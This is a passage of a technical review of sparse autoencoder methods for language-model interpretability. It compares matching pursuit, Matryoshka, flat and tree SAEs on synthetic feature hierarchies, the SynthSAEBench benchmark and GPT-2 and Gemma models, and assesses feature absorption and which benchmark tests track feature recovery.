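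The MP-SAE was also the only method with tied weights. Tying alone prevents absorption in the four-feature design if the SAE has enough latents. The 20-feature experiment uses code from Bussmann and colleagues, who gave the SAE one latent per feature, so tying could well have helped here too.

A flat SAE with tied weights would be the natural control. With the true dictionary, it too would measure each active feature's strength exactly, because features that fire together are orthogonal. It would only have to filter out the inactive siblings, whose latents have dot products of ρ times the active feature's strength. At a similarity of ρ = 0.3, an active feature with strength 1.5 gives its inactive siblings dot products of about 0.45, which a threshold can separate from 1.5. At 0.9, the siblings' dot products rise to 1.35, and subtracting the active feature first becomes valuable. Tied weights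 alone might therefore explain why the MP-SAE recovered the tree exactly at 0 and 0.3, the only two settings where it did.

The planted geometry also favours the MP-SAE, because the team varied only the overlap that their method tolerates. They acknowledge that greedy selection may be brittle under strong noise.

### More overlap, better reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested MP-SAEs on a forest whose features have random, nearly orthogonal directions. They kept the 16,384 features and varied the space from 256 to 1,536 dimensions, with every SAE at an L0 of 25. They increased the training data with the dimension, from about 100 million samples in the smallest space to about 300 million in the largest.

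Their MP-SAE takes a fixed number of steps. On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin had found that this version trained more than three times as fast as one with a stopping rule and reconstructed slightly better.

As the space shrank and the features overlapped more, explained variance fell for every method except the MP-SAE, where it rose even though the smallest space came with the least training data. The MP-SAE's MCC and F1 fell at the same time, so the better reconstruction didn't come from better features. In a separate test at the standard dimension, the team used a tree with up to six levels instead of three, and the MP-SAE again had the best reconstruction and poor recovery. The deeper hierarchy didn't help, though it should have if hierarchy is the method's strength.

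There are theoretical reasons to expect the opposite. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can't always find the best sparse code, even when a slower method could. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows why such encoders do worse when many features are active. If k features of strength 1 are active in random directions, a silent feature's dot product with the input has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/D}$. Subtracting each feature once it is found removes its share of this interference, which should make the remaining features easier to find.

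That argument assumes a correct dictionary. An MP-SAE has to learn its dictionary through the same encoder, and a powerful encoder can reconstruct activations well even with a wrong dictionary. For example, Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged in a pentagon in two dimensions. Rotating the true dictionary by 36 degrees gives the worst possible alignment, with each latent pointing midway between two features. When one feature fires, the true dictionary reconstructs it in one step. The rotated one leaves 35% of the squared length after one step, 3.3% after two and 0.3% after three, so reconstruction error after three steps hardly distinguishes the two dictionaries.

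The same happens in a larger space, but it takes more steps. The table's estimates for the sweep are based on random directions, 34 active features (the benchmark's average) of equal strength, and the SAEs' 4,096 latents.

| Dimensions | 256 | 768 | 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 64 | 21 | 11 |
| A feature's largest overlap with another, on average | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Largest dot product of a silent feature, relative to an active feature's strength | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
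| Share of an unrelated residual that the best latent removes in one step | 5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

In 256 dimensions, interference alone can produce a larger dot product than a real feature, so the encoder will often pick a wrong latent. This still reduces the error, because every step does. The last row shows how much one step gains from latents unrelated to the residual, and the gain is six times as large in 256 dimensions as in 1,536. A flat encoder benefits less from such matches because it computes all its activations from the original input, so several latents may respond to the same component and the reconstruction may include it more than once.

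Two other observations fit this account. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no dead latents in any MP-SAE, as one would expect if a latent in almost any direction eventually matches some residual. On vision models, Costa and colleagues found that MP-SAE dictionaries overlap more as a whole than those of flat SAEs, although the latents that fire together overlap less. They attribute this to conditional orthogonality. It could also mean that training puts little pressure on the latents to stay apart, since the encoder handles the interference.

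### Flexibility in small and large doses

Flat L1 SAEs, like matching pursuit autoencoders, can reconstruct activations well without recovering the planted features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained flat L1 SAEs on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to half of the features firing only when a parent did. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the 200 main runs recovered the full dictionary. The median feature's best match among the latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7.

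These SAEs had simple encoders but used roughly 75 to 120 latents per input, although at most eight features were active on average. That is more latents than the space has dimensions, and an SAE with that many active can fit almost any input, as an MP-SAE can with enough steps. Changing the share of nested features made little difference, so the crowded space seems to have mattered more than the hierarchy.

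A little extra flexibility in the encoder may help. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) describes an AI agent that added a few rounds of correction to a Matryoshka SAE's encoder, each adjusting the activations according to the remaining error. This raised recovery scores on SynthSAEBench by a few percentage points, but beyond three rounds, the latents tracked the planted features less well even though explained variance kept rising. By comparison, an MP-SAE at an L0 of 25 computes a new residual 25 times. The agent tuned and scored its design on the same benchmark, so the best number of rounds may differ elsewhere.

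### Why the two tests disagree

The 20-feature tree has no superposition. Even at a similarity of 0.9, its 20 directions are linearly independent in 20 dimensions, so each activation can be written in only one way as an exact combination of the planted features. At most two features fire at once, and they never interfere. A wrong dictionary therefore has few ways to match the right one. The sweep is always far from these conditions, since even its largest space has 11 features per dimension.

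Width is another difference. The SynthSAEBench SAEs have one latent for every four features, so part of almost every activation comes from features without a latent, and an MP-SAE can use steps to fit that part with unrelated latents. The small width also limits every method's MCC. In the autonomous-research post, a decoder with 4,096 latents at the standard dimension reached an MCC of only about 0.87 even when trained on the true activations.

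The stopping rules also differ. On the small tree, the encoder stops once it has explained the input, so a correct dictionary uses one or two latents. With 25 fixed steps, it continues too long on inputs with fewer than 25 active features and stops too early on inputs with more. As the worked example showed, too few steps make absorption worthwhile. Vompa points out that the ideal number of steps equals the number of active features, which is unknown in practice. But a poor choice of L0 is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the MP-SAE also recovered features poorly at the other L0 values in the main SynthSAEBench comparison.

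Similar feature strengths may add to the problem. Greedy selection works best when a few features are much stronger than the rest, so that the encoder can remove them first without confusion. Vompa uses this to explain why an MP-SAE did especially well at reconstructing a language model's activations. In SynthSAEBench, average strengths range only from 4 to 5. The small tree's strengths are also similar, but its active features are orthogonal, so the order of selection doesn't matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the spread of strengths separately by raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 10. MCC rose but F1 fell for every method, including the MP-SAE, so more varied strengths didn't clearly help.

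The superposition sweep suggests that crowding is a major cause. Researchers could use the same generator to test the effects of width and the stopping rule. They could start with a forest that has fewer features than dimensions and one latent per feature, which would reproduce the small tree's easy conditions at a larger scale. They could then add features, narrow the SAE and fix the number of steps, one change at a time, using a tied flat SAE for comparison to separate the effect of tied weights from that of matching pursuit.

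## Running a large comparison with SynthSAEBench

Small trees let an experimenter inspect every latent, but a method may succeed on them only because the data are easy. SynthSAEBench plants its trees at close to the scale of a small language model. It also fixes the data and the training recipe so different teams can compare scores. A user loads the published data model, trains each method at several L0 levels, scores the latents against the planted features, and changes one property of the data at a time.

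### The data settings

The data model plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Every parent has four children, down to three levels below the root, so each tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the trees' total as 10,884, but 128 × 85 is 10,880, the figure in Chanin's later audit.) The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. Siblings are never active together, and a child's strength scales with its parent's.

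The target firing rates follow a Zipfian distribution with exponent 0.5, from 40% for the first feature to 0.05% for the last. Mean strengths fall from 5 to 4 over the same range, with standard deviations typically around 0.5. The activations have an average length of 28, about the same as in one layer of Pythia-160m.

On average, 34 features fire per input. This number isn't set directly, and it is much lower than the sum of the target rates, about 59, because the trees can't reach their targets. For instance, the 128th root should fire on 3.3% of inputs and its four children on 1.3% each. The children's rates add up to 5.3%, but exclusive children can't fire more often in total than their parent.

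The actual rates follow from the published settings if the features fill the trees level by level, in order of their target rates:

| Depth | Features | Average firing rate | Share of firings without a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (roots) | 128 | 6.4% | 11% |
| 1 | 512 | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 0.36% | about 3% |
| 3 | 8,192 | 0.09% | no children |
| Outside the trees | 5,504 | 0.08% | no children |

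This layout is an inference, but it fits the published numbers well. It gives a total L0 of 34.5, with 25.1 from the first 4,096 features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report about 34 and 25. It also places the first depth-3 sibling group at features 2,688 to 2,691, counting from zero, the same numbers Chanin uses for such a group.

The last column shows that a parent below the roots almost never fires alone, so very few inputs show its direction without a child's. Parent scaling also keeps the ratio of their strengths nearly constant. A single latent that points midway between a parent and its child therefore misses only about 0.5% of their squared length, compared with 1.4% in the 20-feature tree. As a result, absorption adds very little reconstruction error for a flat SAE here.

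### Training at a matched L0

Each SAE has 4,096 latents and trains on 200 million samples in batches of 1,024. The learning rate is 0.0003 and falls linearly to zero over the final third of training. One run takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs at L0 levels from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per level. Using seven levels, as in Chanin's audit, would require 175 SAEs and about 50 GPU-hours.

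Matching the L0 is necessary because a higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision, whatever the method. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the experimenter sets the L0 through k, and for MP-SAEs through the number of steps. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs have only a penalty coefficient, whose effect on L0 is hard to predict. The team therefore wrote a controller that tracks a running average of the L0. After each batch, it changes the coefficient by at most 0.03%, raising it if the average is above the target and lowering it if the average is below. When the L0 is already moving towards the target, the changes are 100 times smaller, which prevents overshooting.

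Latents that stop firing receive no training signal and effectively make the SAE narrower. The standard remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains these dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. In a Matryoshka SAE, this gives the early latents a poor signal. A dead latent among the first 128 should help reduce the large error left by that prefix alone, but the standard loss trains it on the much smaller error left by all the latents together.

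The team's version computes a separate loss for each prefix, which trains the dead latents added by that prefix on that prefix's own error. This left fewer dead latents and gave better scores, especially at low L0. At an L0 of 15, however, dead latents still increased in BatchTopK SAEs and even more in Matryoshka SAEs. Most of these latents fired occasionally, which suggests that training had settled into a poor local minimum. Like MP-SAEs, L1 SAEs avoided dead latents, provided that their penalty rose gradually over the first third of training.

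### Scores by method

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish exact averages over five seeds for two L0 levels:

| Method | F1, L0 25 | MCC, L0 25 | Explained variance, L0 25 | F1, L0 20 | MCC, L0 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.860 | 0.746 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.753 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
| L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 | 0.578 | 0.583 |
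| Matching pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 | 0.444 | 0.675 |

No standard deviation in these columns exceeds 0.005, so training noise can't explain the main differences. At an L0 of 25, the Matryoshka SAE has the best F1 and MCC but reconstructs worse than every method except L1. The MP-SAE has the best reconstruction and the worst F1. About 17% of its latents duplicate another latent's best match, compared with 0.1% for the Matryoshka SAE.

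The Matryoshka SAE's low explained variance may not be a fault. At the firing rates above, a dictionary that recovered the first 4,096 features perfectly and ignored the rest would explain about 77% of the variance, just below what the Matryoshka SAE explains. Part of the MP-SAE's 83.5% presumably comes from the overfitting described earlier. In a different synthetic test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

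The Matryoshka SAE's lead over BatchTopK depends on the L0. Its lead on F1 is 0.147 at an L0 of 25 but only 0.042 at 20, where BatchTopK is slightly ahead on MCC. An SAE that absorbs parents needs fewer latents per input than the true L0, which is about 25 for the first 4,096 features. If it has to use 25 anyway, the extra latents fire wrongly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore attribute the flat SAEs' better results at 20 to absorption.

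A user can choose the L0 at which a method works best. If each method is scored at the better of the two levels, the Matryoshka SAE leads on F1 by 0.061. Even this may overstate its lead. In Chanin's later runs, the F1 of BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs kept improving as L0 fell to 15, the lowest level tested, so their best setting may lie below the range.

No method comes close to a supervised classifier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe on labelled activations for each of the first 4,096 features, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. One linear direction per feature is therefore enough for detection, despite superposition. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because each probe had a threshold tuned for F1, whereas an SAE latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero.

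Much of the gap seems to come from weak or unnecessary firings. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reports that a modified Matryoshka SAE matched the probes at 0.97 and raised MCC to 0.84. The changes included the correction step in the encoder and starting with a larger k, then lowering it during training. In a comment under the post, another researcher reported an F1 of 0.989 with a method that drops the roughly one third of active latents that don't help the reconstruction. This happens after training, so the decoder and the MCC don't change.

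### Changing one property at a time

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso retrained the SAEs on altered versions of the data, mostly at an L0 of 25, to see whether the ranking depends on particular settings. In addition to the superposition sweep that revealed the MP-SAE's overfitting, they varied the depth of the trees, the firing rates, the correlations and the spread of strengths.

The depth test used six levels, 128 roots and two children per parent. The Matryoshka SAE again had the best MCC and F1, and the L1 SAE did poorly on every score. Lowering every firing rate and reducing the SAEs' L0 in proportion also left the general pattern unchanged.

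Stronger correlations raised explained variance for every method except the Matryoshka SAE, whose result the team attributes to dead latents. Hedging would explain the rise in the other methods. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear trend. Varying the number of shared factors behind the correlations from 1 to 100 changed almost nothing.

However, these two tests cover only weak correlations, so neither shows that strong correlations would be harmless. At the standard scale of 0.1 with 25 factors, the normal draws of two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. A positive correlation of that size makes two features that each fire on 5% of inputs fire together on 0.30% of inputs instead of 0.25%. The scale sweep goes up to 0.25, but from about 0.125 the generator's safety rule shrinks the factors back down, so the typical correlation never exceeds about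 0.08 and the upper half of the sweep tests essentially the same data. In the other test, going from 1 factor to 100 raises the typical correlation only from about 0.006 to 0.06.

The one clear surprise came from varying the spread of strengths. At a standard deviation of 10, every method had a higher MCC but a lower F1 and explained variance, and the L1 SAE had the best MCC. The team doesn't know why L1 did best. Absorption carries a larger penalty when strengths vary widely, but this should help every flat SAE, not only L1.

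Besides changing the spread, the test also lowers the true L0, because rectification removes about a third of firings along with any children, while the SAEs' L0 stays at 25. A cleaner version would draw strengths from a positive distribution, such as a log-normal, and keep the firing rates fixed.

### What favours the Matryoshka SAE

The Matryoshka SAE's first three prefix lengths, 128, 512 and 2,048, equal the numbers of features at depths 0, 1 and 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't discuss this match, so what follows is an interpretation of the configuration.

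The match is not exact because prefixes are cumulative, so prefixes that ended where the levels end would have 128, 640 and 2,688 latents. But the mismatch does no harm, because each prefix up to 2,048 is four times as long as the one before it, and each parent has four children. In the layout above, the children of feature i are numbered 4i + 125 to 4i + 128. Feature 600 has children 2,525 to 2,528, so the boundary at 2,048 separates them from their parent. If the latents learn the features in the same order, a boundary separates every child among the first 4,096 features from its parent. A Matryoshka SAE resists absorption only where such a boundary exists, so this setup is close to ideal for it.

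The latents are likely to learn the features in roughly that order, because the roots are the most frequent features and frequency falls with each level. The features outside the trees are all rare too, so the data contain no frequent feature without children. A method that learns frequent features first will therefore learn parents before children, even if the hierarchy itself has no effect on it.

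The depth test gives some evidence that the prefix lengths are not the whole explanation. With two children per parent and the same prefixes, about a quarter of the children among the first 4,096 features would share a group with their parent, and the Matryoshka SAE still did better. But the rates fall with depth in that test too.

A child can't fire more often than its parent, so no generator can fully separate depth from rarity within a tree. It can do so between trees, and several controls would help to separate the possible causes:

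- **Rare trees.** Dividing all rates in half of the trees by 16 would make their roots about as rare as depth-2 features elsewhere. If the Matryoshka SAE recovers frequent parents but absorbs rare ones, its advantage depends on frequency.
- **Frequent features outside the trees.** Swapping some roots with features from the tail would show whether early latents favour parents or just frequent features.
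- **No trees.** Removing the gate and the exclusion rule while keeping every feature's actual firing rate would show how much of the lead remains without a hierarchy. None of the published ablations does this.
- **A missing boundary.** With prefixes of 1,024 and 4,096 only, 896 children would share a group with their parents, and the rest would not. If the boundaries prevent absorption, it should return in the first set and stay low in the second, within the same SAE.
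- **Random prefixes.** In his audit of language-model benchmarks, Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with new prefix lengths at every step, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale from 64 to the full width. On planted trees, this would remove any advantage from lengths that happen to fit.

*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* sorts the latents by firing frequency before computing the prefix losses, among other changes, so that a late latent that learns a frequent feature doesn't have to unlearn it. The post reports more stable training and easier revival of dead latents. Sorting by frequency is almost the same as sorting by depth on this benchmark, so showing that the change helps find hierarchies requires testing it on trees of unequal frequency.

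### An SAE with a quarter of the latents it needs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the recommended width of 4,096 by arguing that SAEs for language models are probably always narrower than the number of true features, which nobody knows. Training an SAE with exactly the right width would therefore be unrealistic and unfair.

This is a good argument for including narrow SAEs, but a weaker one for leaving out wide ones. A low score at 4,096 latents can come from absorption, hedging or both, and the average doesn't show which. The cutoff also falls partway through depth 3, where only 1,408 of the 8,192 features are among the first 4,096. As a result, 1,696 of the depth-2 features have latents of their own while none of their children do. Each of these parents nearly always fires with exactly one of its four children. The latent direction with the lowest squared error therefore includes a quarter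 of each child's direction, so its cosine similarity with the parent is only about 0.89. This effect alone would lower the best MCC to about 0.96, even if every latent fired correctly. The measured ceiling is about 0.87, so other effects must contribute.

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead gave their method, BeFOND, all 16,384 latents and switched parent scaling off. BeFOND infers which latents are on by repeatedly revising an initial guess, without a trained encoder. Once one latent explains part of the input, overlapping latents become less likely to be on. The learning rule also compensates for the slow learning of rare features. BeFOND recovered the dictionary and detected rare features better than SAEs with ordinary one-pass encoders, and its advantage grew with superposition.

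That result suggests the MP-SAE's failure doesn't extend to every iterative encoder. But the scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because both the width and the data differ. Turning off parent scaling may also favor BeFOND, since its latents are binary. Running all the methods at both widths, with and without parent scaling, would show how much each choice matters.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

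1. **Report the actual firing rates.** Give them for each level, together with how often parents fire alone.
2. **Give every method the same tuning effort.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso developed a new auxiliary loss for the Matryoshka SAE and adjusted JumpReLU's settings for this benchmark, while the L1 and BatchTopK SAEs used published recipes.
3. **Tune on one data model and report on others.** Variants with lower rates, higher rates and more varied strengths are already available. New random seeds for the data matter as well, because the five training seeds all use the same planted features.
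4. **Compare at a matched L0 and at each method's best L0.** Extend the range until F1 falls on both sides of the peak.
5. **Score each depth separately.** The 128 roots account for only 3% of the first 4,096 features, so losing all of them would lower an average F1 by about 0.03. Add the absorption test for individual parent-child pairs.
6. **Run the controls first.** A dictionary of the true features gives the explained variance to expect from correct recovery, and random directions give the lowest meaningful MCC.
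7. **Treat thresholds alike.** Either tune a firing threshold for every latent and every probe, or for none.
8. **Report dead latents and keep them in the averages.** Otherwise a method can improve its score by abandoning the difficult features.
9. **Vary the width and the prefixes.** Include one SAE with a latent for every feature, and at least one Matryoshka SAE whose prefixes don't fit the tree.
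10. **Compare differences with the noise.** For two single runs, Chanin's formula requires a gap of about four standard deviations, when the estimate of the standard deviation comes from five runs. For the Matryoshka SAE's F1 at an L0 of 25, that is about 0.008.

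## Whether synthetic results carry over to language models

Researchers compare methods on synthetic activations with planted feature hierarchies to choose better ones for language models. They can't repeat the comparison on a language model because most of its true features are unknown. For the few concepts with known answers, such as a word's first letter, they can check whether an SAE makes the mistakes that the synthetic experiments predict. For most others, they depend on benchmark scores, some of which are poor measures of whether an SAE has recovered the true features.

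### Absorption in a spelling task

Besides planting features in synthetic activations, Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. Their prompts list a few words with their first letters and end with a word whose first letter the model has to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that last word. They then took the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe as the SAE's main latent for that letter.

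No Gemma Scope SAE classified first letters as well as supervised probes. SAEs with a low L0 had precise latents that missed many words, while those with a high L0 had latents that caught more words but were less precise. The best balance of precision and recall came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and 50 to 100 in later layers. SynthSAEBench shows the same trade-off and a similar gap between SAEs and supervised probes.

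A latent can miss words at random, so missed words don't prove absorption. The word "short", the standard example, is a clearer case. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, the main "starts with S" latent has an F1 of 0.81 but misses "short". The decoder of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does when it fires.

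The four-feature design has the same mechanism, but its parent and child are equally strong, so the child's latent ends up with a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. If the child is five times as strong as the parent, full absorption requires a cosine of only about 0.20. Absorption is therefore much harder to see in a language model than in the toy heatmaps. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with the probe by chance.

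To count such cases automatically, the team defined an absorption rate based on ablation, which means switching a latent off and measuring the effect on the model's answer:

1. Find the latents that represent the letter, starting with the best one and adding another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", from counting as absorption.
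2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200 such words, draw a random 200.
3. For each word, estimate how much switching off each active latent would lower the score of the correct letter relative to the average of the other letters.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the most damaging latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

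The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. If the probe gets 900 words right, the letter's latents miss 150 of them, and 90 of those meet the last condition, the rate is 10%. An equivalent calculation would give the fully absorbed four-feature SAE a rate of 20%.

The measure is conservative because it excludes partial absorption and words where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17. By then the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so switching off latents at the word itself has little effect.

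Even so, the team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs absorbed more, with no obvious pattern by layer. Absorption also appeared in L1 SAEs trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs trained on the Llama model, so it doesn't require an L1 penalty, as was also true on planted data. The effect of sparsity fits the synthetic account, in which an SAE gains more from keeping a parent latent off when fewer latents can be active. The effect of width also makes sense, because a latent for "short" can absorb the first-letter feature only if the SAE is wide enough to have a latent for that word.

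Absorption is the best supported of the synthetic predictions. In real SAEs, the parent latent fails to fire when the child does, and the child's decoder contains the parent's direction. Ablations show that the model's answer depends on that direction. But this evidence comes from spelling, where the children are individual words, so it doesn't show how often SAEs absorb more abstract concepts.

### The Matryoshka advantage

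Bussmann and colleagues observed absorption without probes by comparing SAEs of different sizes. They trained flat SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents on a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the 300-latent SAE, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. They contrast this with a Matryoshka SAE of 25,000 latents.

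On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE showed significantly less feature absorption than other designs and its latents overlapped less, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. It also did better on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify a concept, and on removing a chosen concept from the activations. With larger dictionaries, its scores often held steady or improved while those of other designs fell. The SynthSAEBench results are much the same.

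In a later experiment, Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with one to four inner prefixes, drawn at random at each step, and repeated each version with three seeds. Each additional prefix made the reconstruction worse in all three seeds, as expected from the toy calculations, since each prefix loss pulls the SAE away from the best complete reconstruction.

The effect on feature quality was less clear. On sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, two prefixes gave the best result in all three seeds when the classifier could use five latents. An intermediate optimum would fit the trade-off between absorption and hedging. But three seeds would agree by chance one time in 16, and no number of prefixes was consistently best when the classifier used other numbers of latents. The earlier finding that giving shorter prefixes less weight helps on the same model is better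 evidence that this trade-off exists outside toy data.

### Four methods on GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues compared their Tree SAE with TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 24,576 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. The Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had versions with two and four levels, and the team roughly matched the L0 of each Tree SAE level to that of the corresponding part of the Matryoshka SAE. L0 ranged from 32 to 80, except that the matching pursuit SAE had only an upper limit on active latents.

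The Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both absorbed and split features less than the TopK SAE, at every L0 and with either number of levels. The two performed about equally, as the earlier calculations had suggested, since they train on nearly the same loss. The Tree SAE did better than the Matryoshka SAE with 6,144 latents, but the two were close again with 49,152.

The Tree SAE reconstructed better than both the Matryoshka and the TopK SAE, even though a constraint normally reduces accuracy and the Tree SAE had more dead latents than the others. The calculations did not predict this result. The Tree SAE also found more parent-child pairs that met the team's two conditions, but this is weaker evidence because its gate guarantees one of those conditions.

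The MP-SAE did worst, although it reconstructed best, as it does on SynthSAEBench. It absorbed and split features significantly more than even the TopK SAE. Its latents also overlapped more and were harder to interpret, increasingly so at higher L0.

| | 20-feature tree | SynthSAEBench | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE | absorbs parents | recovery between Matryoshka and MP-SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU) | absorbs more than Matryoshka |
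| Matryoshka SAE | absorbs less, mixes siblings | best recovery, weak reconstruction | absorbs less than TopK |
| Tree SAE | no published test | no published test | level with Matryoshka on absorption, better reconstruction |
| MP-SAE | exact recovery at low overlap | best reconstruction, poor recovery | best reconstruction, most absorption |

This is the clearest failure of transfer. Based on the small tree alone, someone would have chosen the MP-SAE for GPT-2, but the SynthSAEBench results would have led them to avoid it. The result was similar on a second language model, Gemma 2 2B. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* describes MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on 300 million tokens of that model's activations, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso summarise the outcome as excellent reconstruction but poor benchmark scores.

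The absorption score on GPT-2, as Cao and colleagues describe it, counts cases in which a letter's main latents fail to detect the letter. The score doesn't by itself show why they fail. An MP-SAE that uses its latents to fit interference, as it seems to do on SynthSAEBench, would also miss many letters. Those misses would be poor recall rather than absorption, because no particular child feature would be responsible for them.

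Real absorption is also plausible. The word "short" always starts with S, and the activation may represent the word and its first letter in nearly fixed proportions. A single latent can then account for both in one step, which helps when the number of steps is limited. In the 20-feature tree, parent and child strengths varied independently and the encoder could take as many steps as it needed. A toy tree with fixed proportions and a limit of one or two steps would test whether these differences can reverse the result.

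Tied weights and the "snap loss" also worked in small tests but apparently not on language models. The weakness of tied weights, like that of the MP-SAE, showed up on harder synthetic data.

### A prediction that failed its own test

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a formula, rather than a ranking, carries over to language models. The formula gives the threshold at which an SAE should represent a family of concepts by the shared parent alone. They preregistered a test using a public TopK SAE for Pythia-160m and 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a hierarchical database of words. For each family, they measured how often the same latent was the most active one across the family's words. Families with a lower threshold should share a latent more often, and the team required a rank correlation of −0.6 or below. The correlation was +0.41, and repeats on another part of Pythia-160m and on Pythia-410m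 gave +0.12 and +0.49.

The team attributes the result to family size, because any one latent wins a larger share of a small family by chance. The test also fits the theory badly, because the formula depends on how many children are active at once and the team used the number of children in the family instead. They fed in the words one at a time, and with only one active child the formula has no threshold.

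They then developed a second measure, which compares decoder directions with directions for the parent and its children, and fixed it before trying it on new families. The correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and randomly regrouping the children didn't reproduce them. However, the two layers needed different definitions of the parent's direction, and the layer 6 definition did not clearly beat random groupings at layer 11. The team also has no control that matches families on word frequency, decoder norm, depth in WordNet and similarity of wording all at once. Adding the parent's direction to the activations shifted the model's output by exactly as much as adding a child's. The results suggest that the SAE's decoder reflects families of words, but they don't confirm the threshold.

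### Which language-model scores track recovery

Most other comparisons on language models use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* puts planted features to a different use, as a way to check the tests themselves. Chanin built versions of three of them for SynthSAEBench, where the true recovery scores are available, and compared the rankings across 35 trained SAEs:

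- Sparse probing has to detect single planted features and combinations of them, such as "feature A or feature B", because a human concept may correspond to several features.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most for one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for related classes still work.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) switches off latents to remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a biased classifier.

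Two further tests need real text or a real model, so planted data can't validate them. In autointerp, one language model describes a latent from examples and another uses the description to predict when it fires. RAVEL checks whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. Chanin instead examined both tests on a Gemma Scope SAE by shuffling its decoder, as in the synthetic control.

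| Test | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | Same SAE, decoder shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | +0.82 | +0.46 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| TPP, 10 latents off | −0.03 | −0.69 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | +0.65 | +0.41 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| SCR, 500 latents off | −0.64 | −0.42 | | |
| Autointerp | | | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL, disentangling score | | | 0.697 | 0.290 |

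The sparse probing correlations come from probes that use 16 latents, on concepts that combine features with and without latents of their own. On this evidence, sparse probing is the best indicator of recovery, but its accuracy can be too close to the maximum to distinguish between SAEs. For single features, almost every SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP and SCR did badly. SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even with only 10 latents switched off. On three variants of the synthetic data, its correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. On Gemma 2 2B, TPP scores fell during training whenever the test switched off 50 or more latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin advises against using either test.

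Shuffling the decoder barely changes sparse probing and autointerp scores. Both depend only on when latents fire, so they miss the part of absorption that is in the decoder. Sparse probing can still detect that a parent latent fails to fire if the classifier is limited to one latent. A classifier with 16 latents can combine the parent's latent with those of the children that absorbed it, which hides the fault.

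Given these findings, Bussmann and colleagues' results on concept removal are weak evidence, because they come from SCR and TPP. Their sparse probing results are more reliable. The comparison on GPT-2 small used neither SCR nor TPP, but its interpretability score has the limitation just described, and good reconstruction does not show that the features are good.

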